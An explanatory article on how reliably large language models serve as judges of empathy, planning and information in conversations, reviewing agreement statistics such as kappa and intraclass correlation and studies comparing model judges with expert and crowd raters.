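# How reliably language models judge emotion, planning and information in conversation

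## What a model judge does and how its reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM), the kind of computer program behind chatbots, learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Developers now also use LLMs to grade conversations, and a model in this role is called an LLM judge. It receives a conversation, or one reply from it, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a choice between replies. Companies and researchers use the results to compare systems, decide which version to release and train new models.

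Human raters did this work before and remain the usual standard of comparison, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic measures count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues point out in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) that such measures correlate weakly with human judgement in open-ended dialogue, where many different replies would do equally well. An LLM judge is cheap and needs no reference answer, but its scores may not be equally reliable for every kind of quality. It could be good at checking that a reply gives the right opening hours and bad at telling whether the same reply would comfort anyone.

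### How a judge produces a score

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, describes the usual parts of a judge's prompt. The prompt states the task, names a criterion, often with a definition, and specifies the form of the answer. It may also give the model a role, such as expert evaluator, and include worked examples or a reference answer. The criteria and the meaning of each score make up the rubric. In one rubric for mental-health support, reproduced in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the judge rates a reply's guidance from 1 to 5. A 5 requires "specific, actionable steps or clear advice", and a 1 means the reply offers no meaningful direction.

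A pointwise judge scores each reply alone, a pairwise judge picks the better of two replies, and a listwise judge ranks several. The simplest way to get a pointwise score is to have the model write a digit. Software can instead read the probability the model assigns to each possible digit and average the digits using those probabilities as weights, so a model that assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 5 gives a score of 4.4. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) scored summaries this way to avoid the randomness of generated answers.

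A judge's verdict can depend on whether it compares replies or scores them separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases in which a judge picks a clear winner between two replies although its separate scores for them barely differ. The paper also distinguishes a judge's consistency over repeated trials from its agreement with other judges. Consistency is often the easiest property to demonstrate, but a model that returns the same wrong score ten times is also perfectly consistent.

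A reward model also turns a reply into a number, but its developers train it only to do that. They typically collect human preferences between replies and adjust the model until it scores the preferred replies higher. They then use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several candidate replies. An LLM judge works from written criteria, which its user can change by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no reasons. The roles can overlap. Chehbouni and colleagues describe developers who turn a prompted judge's preferences into a training signal.

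### Emotional, planning and informational quality

An invented exchange shows the three kinds of quality being judged. Late on a Friday, Leila writes to her brother Sam that she has ruined everything. She says she has missed that day's deadline for a scholarship and cannot face asking her supervisor for another favour. Sam knows that the university has moved the deadline to Monday at five. He replies that it sounds like an awful week and that anyone would be upset. Then he tells her the new deadline before mentioning that the form needs one letter of reference, which her old tutor could write.

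Sam's first sentence falls under the emotional dimension, which covers how well a speaker notices, acknowledges and responds to another person's feelings. The planning dimension covers how a speaker chooses what to say based on what the other person knows, believes and wants. Sam sees that Leila believes something false and that advice about the form would make no sense to her until he corrects it. He also remembers her reluctance about the supervisor and suggests someone else. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to reason from them. The informational dimension covers whether the day, the hour and the number of letters are correct and complete, and whether Leila gets her application in. If Sam gave the wrong hour, his message would be as kind and as well suited to what Leila knows and wants, but she might miss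 the deadline.

This is a working grouping, not an established taxonomy, and published rubrics use different categories. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) rates replies to people seeking support on seven attributes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 questions from four rubrics. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out customers' requests, considers satisfaction alongside task success.

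| Dimension | What the judge should look for | Names in published rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Feelings noticed, acknowledged and answered | Empathy and understanding in Badawi and colleagues; validated emotions and dismissing emotions in Kumar and colleagues; empathy in Elizabeth and colleagues |
| Planning | Words that fit the other person's knowledge, beliefs and wants | Goal and secret in rubrics for role-played social tasks; intention in tests of theory of mind |
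| Informational | Accurate, sufficient content and a finished task | Guidance and informativeness in Badawi and colleagues; practical advice in Kumar and colleagues; task success in *GAUGE* |

An attribute's name is a poor guide to whether it concerns emotion, planning or information. Badawi and colleagues define "helpfulness" as the capacity to reduce distress, which makes it an emotional attribute. Their "understanding" covers the user's emotional experience and mental state, so it also involves planning. Practical advice comes from a rubric for perceived empathy. Planning is the hardest of the three to judge from a transcript. Kumar and colleagues observe that intentions aren't visible there, so a question about them encourages guessing by both human raters and models.

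### Statistics for agreement

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it gives the same score as a person. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) shows that this count ignores both agreement by chance and the seriousness of disagreements. In its example, two medical experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. They agreed on 23, or about 70%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, and all ten disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which is less serious than calling a pathological recording normal.

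Weighted kappa accounts for both facts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if each rater had given the same mix of scores at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under quadratic weighting, a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one step. The two experts' average squared distance was 0.30, compared with 1.30 expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.30/1.30, or 0.77. The same ratings give 0.66 with linear weights and 0.55 with no weights, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing its weights. Vanbelle and colleagues also advise against the common verbal labels, such as "fair" or "substantial", partly because the cut-offs are subjective.

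Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and several types of scale, and it penalizes disagreements more when the scores are further apart, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains. It also allows for missing ratings, which is useful when different people rate different conversations. Its main drawback, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not separate systematic bias from random error. A low value could mean that raters' scores vary randomly or that one rater is consistently stricter than the rest.

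The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can make that separation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance measures how widely scores spread. For conversations, the variance of interest comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from random error and from raters who score high or low across the board. The two forms of the ICC differ in whether they count that last part:

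Consistency ICC = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Agreement ICC = real variance / (real variance + rater bias variance + error variance)

Badawi and colleagues use both forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC). They use the consistency form to show whether people and judges agree on which replies are better, and the agreement form to show whether the judge also uses the human scale properly. Quadratic weighted kappa, in its usual form, estimates the agreement ICC once a sample has more than about 20 items, so studies that report kappa and studies that report the agreement ICC use more similar methods than the different names suggest.

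In an invented example, an expert scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1 because the judge's scores have the same order and spacing as the expert's. The agreement ICC is 0.77 because each of the judge's scores is one point higher. The extra point doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which reply is best, but it does matter to someone who releases only chatbots scoring 4 or above, because the judge passes a reply that the expert rated 3.

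Offsets like this occur in practice, usually alongside other errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores from two small judges averaged 23.04 and 9.54 points above the human ratings, and their correlations with those ratings were only 0.275 and 0.340. The two judges correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.531. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

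An ordinary correlation, like the consistency ICC, is unaffected by a constant offset between two raters' scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. It warned against reading these correlations as agreement on the scores.

### Narrow ranges and noisy references

All these coefficients are lower when the replies differ less in quality, even if the judge is equally precise, which matters whenever someone compares two dimensions. Suppose a judge's random errors have a variance of 0.02. If the real quality of the replies has a variance of 0.18, the ICC is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 0.90. If the replies are nearly alike, with a real variance of 0.02, the ICC is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.02), or 0.50.

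Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated the effect with a real judge's error rate. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against ten-item lists of claims and got 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. Zhu then held the error rate at that level and simulated sets of answers with different amounts of variation in quality. Across these sets, a standard reliability coefficient for such checklists ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors at all, so the value of 0.52 reflected the test material rather than the judge's errors.

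This probably affects ratings of conversations too. If developers have trained every chatbot in a comparison to sound warm, the replies will differ little in empathy and may differ a good deal in accuracy, so a judge that is equally precise on both will look worse at empathy. Published scores do cluster in a narrow range. For example, Elizabeth and colleagues report that most human scores for relevance, proactivity and two other dimensions lay between 6 and 10 on a nominal scale of 0 to 100. Part of that may be a quirk of the data, since scores in the accompanying test set ran from 1 to 10, but even on the shorter scale those ratings fill only the upper half. Publishing the spread of the scores and the average size of the judge's errors beside any coefficient is a sensible precaution, and Vanbelle and colleagues recommend much the same.

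Errors in the human ratings cause a different distortion. If raters disagree at random about how comforting a reply is, no judge can predict the random part, and its correlation with them falls however good it is. The usual correction, which *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to questionnaire data, is:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

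Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.45 with human ratings of empathy and 0.65 with human ratings of informativeness. The judge's scores have a reliability of 0.9 on both, while the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 for empathy and 0.9 for informativeness. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this unreliability. The corrected correlations are 0.67 for empathy and 0.72 for informativeness, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. Most of the judge's apparent weakness on emotion therefore comes from disagreement among the human raters.

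The correction needs good estimates of reliability, which are hardest to get where the correction is largest. If the true reliability of the empathy ratings were 0.7, the corrected figure would be 0.57 rather than 0.67. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports this problem with short questionnaires, where reliability was underestimated and the corrected correlations were therefore inflated. The correction also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how wordy 25 models said they were with how wordy people found them. Correction raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, largely because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, but the confidence interval around the uncorrected correlation included zero.

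### Single conversations and system averages

Averaging ratings reduces random error, so agreement rises with the number of ratings behind each score. In Narayanan's data, a single crowdworker's ratings of summary coherence had a reliability of 0.49, and the mean of five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.83. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) likewise found single-rater ICCs between 0.492 and 0.545, and acceptable reliability for the averaged ratings.

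Averaging over conversations has an even stronger effect, because a study may have hundreds of them. Suppose real differences between chatbots have a variance of 0.1, and everything else, from the topic of the conversation to the rater's mood, adds 0.9. One conversation per chatbot then gives a reliability of 0.10. Averaging 100 conversations per chatbot cuts the unwanted variance to 0.009 and raises the reliability to 0.92, although the judge's score for any one conversation is as uncertain as before.

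A figure for whole systems is therefore not directly comparable with a figure for single conversations. Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over 1,000 conversations before computing an ICC, while Kumar and colleagues compared ratings conversation by conversation. A higher number from Badawi and colleagues' design would not mean that counselling replies are easier to judge.

Human and judge averages for a system can also differ. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how well models assess scientific connections, reports a correlation of 0.958 between human and judge averages for 12 systems, but one of the 12 averaged 3.48 from people and 2.25 from the judge on a five-point scale. Averaging cancels random errors but does not remove a consistent bias against one system's style.

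### Four kinds of reference

Every figure above depends on the reference the judge is compared with, which may be ratings from experts, lay raters or the participants themselves, or a recorded outcome. The choice of reference can affect the figure more than the choice of judge.

Narayanan tested one judge against two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries on the same four qualities. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the three experts and 0.04 with the five crowdworkers. As model size grew 64-fold, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The crowdworkers were not guessing, since they agreed well with one another. Their ratings varied with the source article but hardly with which system had written the summary. Both panels' averages were reliable but measured different things, so correcting for unreliable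 references would not have exposed the problem. Expertise may not explain the whole difference between the panels, because the experts had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating. The results also come from summaries, so they may not apply to conversations.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that the models' graded ratings correlated more highly with those of non-experts than with those of experts. This does not contradict Narayanan's result, because the 2024 study pools different tasks, while Narayanan's compares the two groups on the same texts. Given both results, we cannot assume that model judges generally agree more with either group.

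Participants have knowledge that outside raters lack. For one question in Kumar and colleagues' material, raters estimate how far a reply would make the other person feel validated. Leila could answer that question about Sam's message from experience, while an expert could only infer the answer. Her answer would be little help in checking whether Sam had the deadline right. The natural reference for that is the university's record.

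Satisfaction ratings can fail to track whether a task succeeded. In *GAUGE*, three people rated their satisfaction with 150 transcripts of agents handling requests. Two model judges correlated 0.846 and 0.827 with those ratings, about as high as the human ceiling of 0.85, but the human ratings themselves correlated −0.147 with task success.

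## Empathic communication: a model compared with trained experts

Kumar and colleagues asked three experts, a crowd of lay raters and three language models the same 21 questions about empathic communication. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They conclude that models generally judge empathic communication reliably in the contexts where experts do. That conclusion holds for most of the 21 questions, but it fails badly on whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings, which matters a good deal in practice.

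### The conversations and the raters

The 200 conversations come in equal numbers from four datasets, each with its own rubric. People wrote all the supportive replies. In Empathetic Dialogues, pairs of crowdworkers have short exchanges in which one describes a situation that fits an assigned emotion, such as guilt. EPITOME pairs posts from mental-health forums on Reddit with single replies. For Perceived Empathy, people recorded a difficult situation from their own lives and strangers replied in writing. Lend an Ear is the team's own pilot, in which participants spent four minutes comforting a non-human chat partner with a problem at work. A quarter of what the abstract calls "real-world conversations" therefore had a person on only one side.

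Each rubric has three to nine questions, scored on scales of three, five or seven points. Each question applies to 50 conversations, so each expert and each model produced 1,050 scores.

The experts are three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They worked from a brief overview and the crowdworkers' questions, without the joint practice that communication researchers normally use to make coders' ratings consistent. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompt contained more guidance than the experts received, including a long guide to empathic listening, based on the team's own reading of the research, and three example conversations with expert scores. The models therefore had a good description of the experts' standards, and might do worse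 with a one-line prompt.

### Agreement across the 21 questions

Pairs of experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. To test the models and the crowd, Kumar and colleagues used the median of the three expert scores as the reference. Gemini's agreement with that reference had a median of 0.60 across the questions, and the crowd's had a median of 0.33. (The preprint also gives 0.20 for the crowd in its discussion, but its item-by-item figures support 0.33.)

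Gemini's ratings were closer to the experts' than crowdworkers' ratings were on 18 of the 21 questions. Crowdworkers did better on relevance, fluency and whether a reply expressed warmth. Their average scores were higher than the experts' on 18 questions, so leniency may partly explain their low weighted kappa.

The model's 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 are not directly comparable. The 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares the model with a summary of three experts, which cancels some of their individual quirks. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn against reading their own, similar results as a narrow win for the model. By a rough calculation, if every pair of experts agrees at 0.58, a fourth expert of the same quality would agree with the average of the other three at about 0.67. Gemini falls somewhat short of that standard.

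*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a fairer comparison, which leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted person agrees better with the remaining raters. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for datasets in which different people rate different items. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed. Kumar and colleagues have only 50 items per question, although three experts scored every item.

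The medians also don't show how widely the results vary between questions. The last column below gives the range across all three models and two prompt styles, one with worked examples and one that asked the model to reason first.

| Question and rubric | Pairs of experts (median) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd | All three models, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.49 to 0.80 |
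| Exploring the person's feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.51 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 to 0.68 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.64 |
| Single empathy rating (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
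| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.14 |

Some of Gemini's main results lie above the range in the last column, even though that range, taken from the supplement, includes Gemini with the same kind of prompt. For prompts with worked examples, the supplement's median figures over all 21 questions are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. "Near-expert" is therefore a fair description of Gemini's headline result but a generous one for GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues justify focusing on Gemini by noting that the models agreed fairly well with one another, but GPT-4o still agreed less closely with the experts.

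### Visible markers and clear rubrics

The questions at the top of the table concern things that a rater can point to. A supporter who encourages elaboration asks questions, and two raters reading the same transcript will both notice them. Practical advice is also easy to spot. It is harder to judge whether a reply communicates understanding, because no particular words are enough to show it. A rater has to infer what the supporter grasped and how the other person would take the reply.

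Unsolicited advice falls somewhere in between. A rater can see advice in the conversation but must also decide whether the other person had asked for it. That may be why the supplement's figures are much lower for this question than for practical advice, although the experts found it nearly as easy to answer.

Gemini tended to disagree more with the experts on questions where the experts disagreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the kappas for agreement among experts and for agreement between Gemini and the experts correlate at 0.67. The corresponding correlation for the crowd is only 0.17. Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to how clear the questions are. Matthew Groh, the study's senior author, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

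That claim calls for caution, because a correlation of 0.67 accounts for a little under half of the variation between questions. Some of the correlation could also come from the conversations rather than the wording. For example, some supporters ask many questions and others ask none, so scores for encouraging elaboration probably vary a lot, which would raise every kappa for that question.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives better evidence about wording because its experiment changed only the rubric. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chats about supplied facts, neither kind of agreement met the criteria for an effect that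 Han and Kim had set in advance. Clearer wording may therefore make judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to people. However, the human raters had used the original rubrics, so the experiment does not show whether clearer wording would help people agree.

How reliably people rate empathy can depend as much on their training as on the question. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a model with psychology students who had practised a shared coding scheme. Interpretation, EPITOME's name for communicating understanding, had the highest model–human agreement of the four empathy items, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75. Among Kumar and colleagues' experts, who had no such practice, it was one of the least reliable questions. The studies used different material and statistics, so their results aren't directly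 comparable, but the contrast suggests that understanding is not inherently too vague to rate.

### A reply that divided experts and crowd

One of the Reddit exchanges shows how experts and crowdworkers can read the same words differently. Someone wrote about being alone. The person replying acknowledged that being alone is difficult, mentioned reconnecting with an old friend, and asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" EPITOME scores each quality as none, weak or strong.

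All three experts scored the question as weak exploration, while the crowdworker scored it as strong. The experts found it superficial and noted that it pushed the work of finding support back onto the person who needed it. They also scored understanding as weak, citing the remark about being alone, which paraphrases what the person had said. The crowdworker scored understanding as strong, citing the old friend, a detail about the supporter's own life. The models' scores agreed with the experts' on both exploration and understanding.

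Everyone noticed the supporter's question because it had a visible marker, but the marker didn't show whether the question was good. This crowdworker, like the others, had at most an hour of training. The same pattern appears across the dataset, where crowdworkers found strong communication of understanding in 50% of the conversations and experts found it in 20%.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions. Their ratings are not necessarily wrong, since in another of the datasets the people who had asked for support gave ratings closer to those of lay raters than to those of experts. The example does show that Gemini's high agreement is with a particular professional standard.

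### Why F1 scores mislead

Many studies of LLM judges treat the expert rating as the correct answer and report an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. For a rating scale, researchers can compute F1 for each rating and average the results, or split the scale into high and low and compute it once. Kumar and colleagues calculated F1 both ways and argue that neither suits ratings of this kind.

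Averaged F1 gives no credit for near misses. Suppose an expert gives seven replies the scores 1 through 7, one each, and a judge scores every reply one point higher except the last, which is already at the maximum. The judge has ranked the replies almost perfectly, and weighted kappa is 0.89, but averaged F1 is about 0.10 because only one score matches exactly.

F1 also falls as categories are added, because longer scales leave more room for near misses. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on the seven-point scale of Perceived Empathy. But their mean kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60), so choosing between the rubrics by F1 would have favored the one on which the experts agreed less.

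Splitting the scale creates a different problem, because the result depends on the cut-off. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score ranged from 45 to 94.7 across cut-offs. With a favorable cut-off, the score could reach 100 on every question in Perceived Empathy.

Omar and colleagues point out that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so even with a well-chosen F1 score, a human could not score perfectly either, and the highest attainable score varies by task. Kumar and colleagues address this by reporting how well the experts agree and judging the model against that level of agreement.

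Kappa has its own weakness, which is that a single judgement can change it substantially when one category is rare. Suppose 4 of 50 replies dismiss someone's feelings. A judge that never flags dismissal scores 0.96 on F1 for the common category but 0 on kappa, so kappa better reflects its failure to detect any dismissive replies. But a judge that catches three of the four and raises three false alarms has a kappa of 0.56, and missing one more would lower that by 0.17, to 0.39.

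Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa with such imbalances. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 because one verdict was likely to dominate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) rejects kappa because it can fall close to zero for a rare category even when the judge handles that category well. For rare behaviours, it seems safest to publish the counts of hits, misses and false alarms as well.

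### Where the conclusion holds and where it fails

The experts reached a median kappa of at least 0.58 on ten of the 21 questions. Gemini reached that level on nine of those ten. It fell just short, at 0.53, on whether a reply would make someone feel understood. This is good evidence that the model is reliable where experts are.

Low agreement among experts does not by itself prevent a model from being a useful judge. Of the eleven questions where the experts agreed less, Gemini still reached 0.58 on six, including validating emotions and communicating understanding. This is possible because the median of three ratings can be fairly stable even when the individual experts differ.

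Gemini reached 0.35 on the single empathy rating, compared with a median of 0.53 for the experts. For this rating, raters judge whether the responses demonstrated an understanding of the person's feelings, and they must decide for themselves how much a warm phrase or a good question should count. In the supplement, Gemini reached 0.45 and 0.55 on the same question, so this weakness may depend on the run or the prompt.

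Models do worse at judging whether a reply dismisses emotions. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, while the models' agreement with the experts never rose above 0.17 under any prompt. The rarity of dismissive replies may have lowered the models' score, but the experts rated the same 50 conversations and agreed with each other much more. Dismissive replies can also sound friendly. In one of the Lend an Ear conversations, the supporter writes, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowdworkers put the line in four different categories, one of which was validating emotions.

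*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) uses EPITOME to score coaching chatbots and cites the finding that Gemini agrees with experts more closely than crowdworkers do. This reliance is reasonable because Gemini did well on EPITOME's questions.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the earlier study in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. They used GPT-4o to score 2,904 conversations on all six Lend an Ear questions and found that coaching reduced the dismissal of emotions by 0.43 standard deviations. In the earlier study's supplement, GPT-4o's agreement with experts on the dismissal question was 0.11 with worked examples and 0.05 with reasoning. Random scoring errors would tend to hide an effect of coaching, so the scores probably reflect some real change in the conversations, but it is uncertain whether that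 change was in dismissal.

The overall score, which combines all six questions, has better support. In a follow-up, 150 people chose between pairs of conversations, and the ranking based on their choices correlated 0.75 with the model's overall scores. People picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point and 93% when they differed by ten. The score difference on any single question did not significantly predict whether people and the model agreed.

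The original study covers English text between strangers, without tone of voice or shared history, which limits what its results can show about chatbots. The experts' lack of joint practice also makes 0.58 a low standard. The paper cites earlier work in which trained coders using a related framework reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, compared with a median of 0.55 here. Better-trained experts would set a higher standard, but they would also provide a less noisy reference, which could raise the model's figure.

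Perhaps the largest gap is that people wrote every reply, whereas developers mostly want to judge chatbots' replies. Agreement with experts may be lower on chatbots' replies because they are more alike. In the coaching study, messages from four models that played the supporter were much closer to one another in meaning than the participants' messages were.

Chatbots also have faults that the 21 questions don't measure. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Groh warns of "over-validation", such as telling someone they did everything right. None of the four rubrics covers whether validation is deserved.

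Chi and colleagues address both gaps. They collected GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or seeking advice on Reddit, and had two newer judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how far each reply soothed the person, offered another view of events or endorsed the person's own view. Two clinically trained raters independently scored 60 of the replies. The judges' agreement (kappa) with the average of the two raters' scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three qualities. The raters' agreement with each other fell from 0.80 on soothing to 0.40 on endorsement, so the judges' reliability varied much less than the experts' did. Chi and colleagues deliberately sampled replies with both high and low endorsement, which tends to raise kappa. The confidence interval for the raters' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, which is too wide to tell whether the judges would match a third clinician on endorsement.

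## Counselling replies: the same judges rating information and emotion

Kumar and colleagues' questions are nearly all about emotional support, so their study provides little evidence on whether models judge information better than emotion. Badawi and colleagues had the same judges rate the same replies on both. They conclude that model judges are reliable on guidance and informativeness, less certain on empathy, and unreliable on safety and relevance. Their data are good evidence that judges overrate empathy. The evidence for the rest of the conclusion is weaker, mainly because the experts' scores varied much more on some attributes than on others.

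### The replies and the experts

Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 single messages from people seeking help, taken from three public collections of counselling material. Each message has ten replies. One is the original human reply, sometimes reworded by ChatGPT, and the other nine come from language models told to answer as a licensed psychiatrist. Four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which makes 70,000 scores per judge. Three experts with psychiatric training used the same rubric and did not know who had written each reply.

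Badawi and colleagues do not report how well the experts agreed. They estimate that each conversation took 5 to 10 minutes and the whole task 80 to 170 hours, which is consistent with only one expert rating each conversation. At that pace, an expert had four to nine seconds per score, including reading the ten replies. Without an agreement figure, readers can't tell how much of a judge's disagreement with the experts on empathy comes from expert error.

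In a companion study, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two experts, both co-authors of the paper, independently rated 500 similar conversations. The paper merges their scores and again gives no figure for how closely they agreed.

One conversation from the MentalAlign-70k paper shows how the judges' agreement with a human expert can vary by attribute. In it, someone describes constant worry and feeling fat and self-conscious. On informativeness, the expert gave two of the ten replies a 2 and the rest a 4 or 5, and all four judges also put those two at or near the bottom. On empathy, the expert's scores averaged 3.4, while GPT-4o gave nine of the ten replies a 5. On safety, the expert and all four judges gave every reply a 5, so their agreement is no evidence that any of the judges would notice an unsafe reply.

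### Inflated empathy scores

All four judges rated empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 points (o4-mini) to 0.82 points (GPT-4o) on average. On informativeness, the judges' averages ranged from 0.14 below the experts' to 0.46 above. The experts' averages for the two attributes were almost identical, at about 4.0, so the judges had about equal room to overrate both. This difference is the study's best evidence that judges rate emotion differently from information.

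However, the judges' errors did not divide neatly between emotion and information. GPT-4o overrated guidance by 0.77 points, nearly as much as empathy, and Claude overrated understanding by only 0.03. The judges overrated safety by only 0.12 to 0.25 points, but the most they could have overrated it was about 0.3, because the experts' average was already about 4.7 out of 5.

Stock phrases may be part of the cause. The paper quotes the openings of nine models' replies to a 19-year-old worried about mood swings, and six praise their courage or their decision to seek help. A judge that gives credit for such a phrase would score all six highly, whereas an expert reading ten replies in a row might give it less weight. Badawi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

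They do argue that calibration can correct a consistent bias, using the example of empathy scores that are all exactly 0.8 points too high. GPT-4o's actual empathy scores were too high on average, but they were also bunched together, with a standard deviation of 0.60 compared with 0.98 for the experts' scores. Subtracting 0.82 from each would correct the average but leave no reply above 4.18, even those that deserve a 5. A better correction would also spread the scores out, but this would magnify the judge's random errors.

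GPT-4o rated the replies 4.78 for empathy on average, while the experts rated the same replies 3.96. With a minimum score of 4.5, the replies would pass on GPT-4o's uncorrected ratings.

### Rankings based on nine averages

To measure reliability, Badawi and colleagues averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations and compared the judge's averages with the experts'. They left out one source per judge so that no judge graded its own replies. Each intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore calculated from nine pairs of averages. The paper describes this as removing the judge's whole model family, but only one of the ten sources was removed, so GPT-4o's scores for GPT-4o-mini stayed in.

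The table gives the range across the four judges for each attribute. The second column shows the lowest and highest of the experts' averages for the ten sources. The paper does not report the average for the human replies, but it can be inferred from the other published averages.

| Attribute and the paper's group | Experts' averages, lowest to highest source | Consistency ICC | Agreement ICC | Judge's average minus experts' |
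|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (cognitive) | 2.1 to 4.5 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness (cognitive) | 2.5 to 4.8 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance (cognitive) | 3.9 to 4.9 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety (cognitive) | 4.4 to 5.0 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy (affective) | 2.8 to 4.6 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
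| Helpfulness (affective) | 2.6 to 4.7 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
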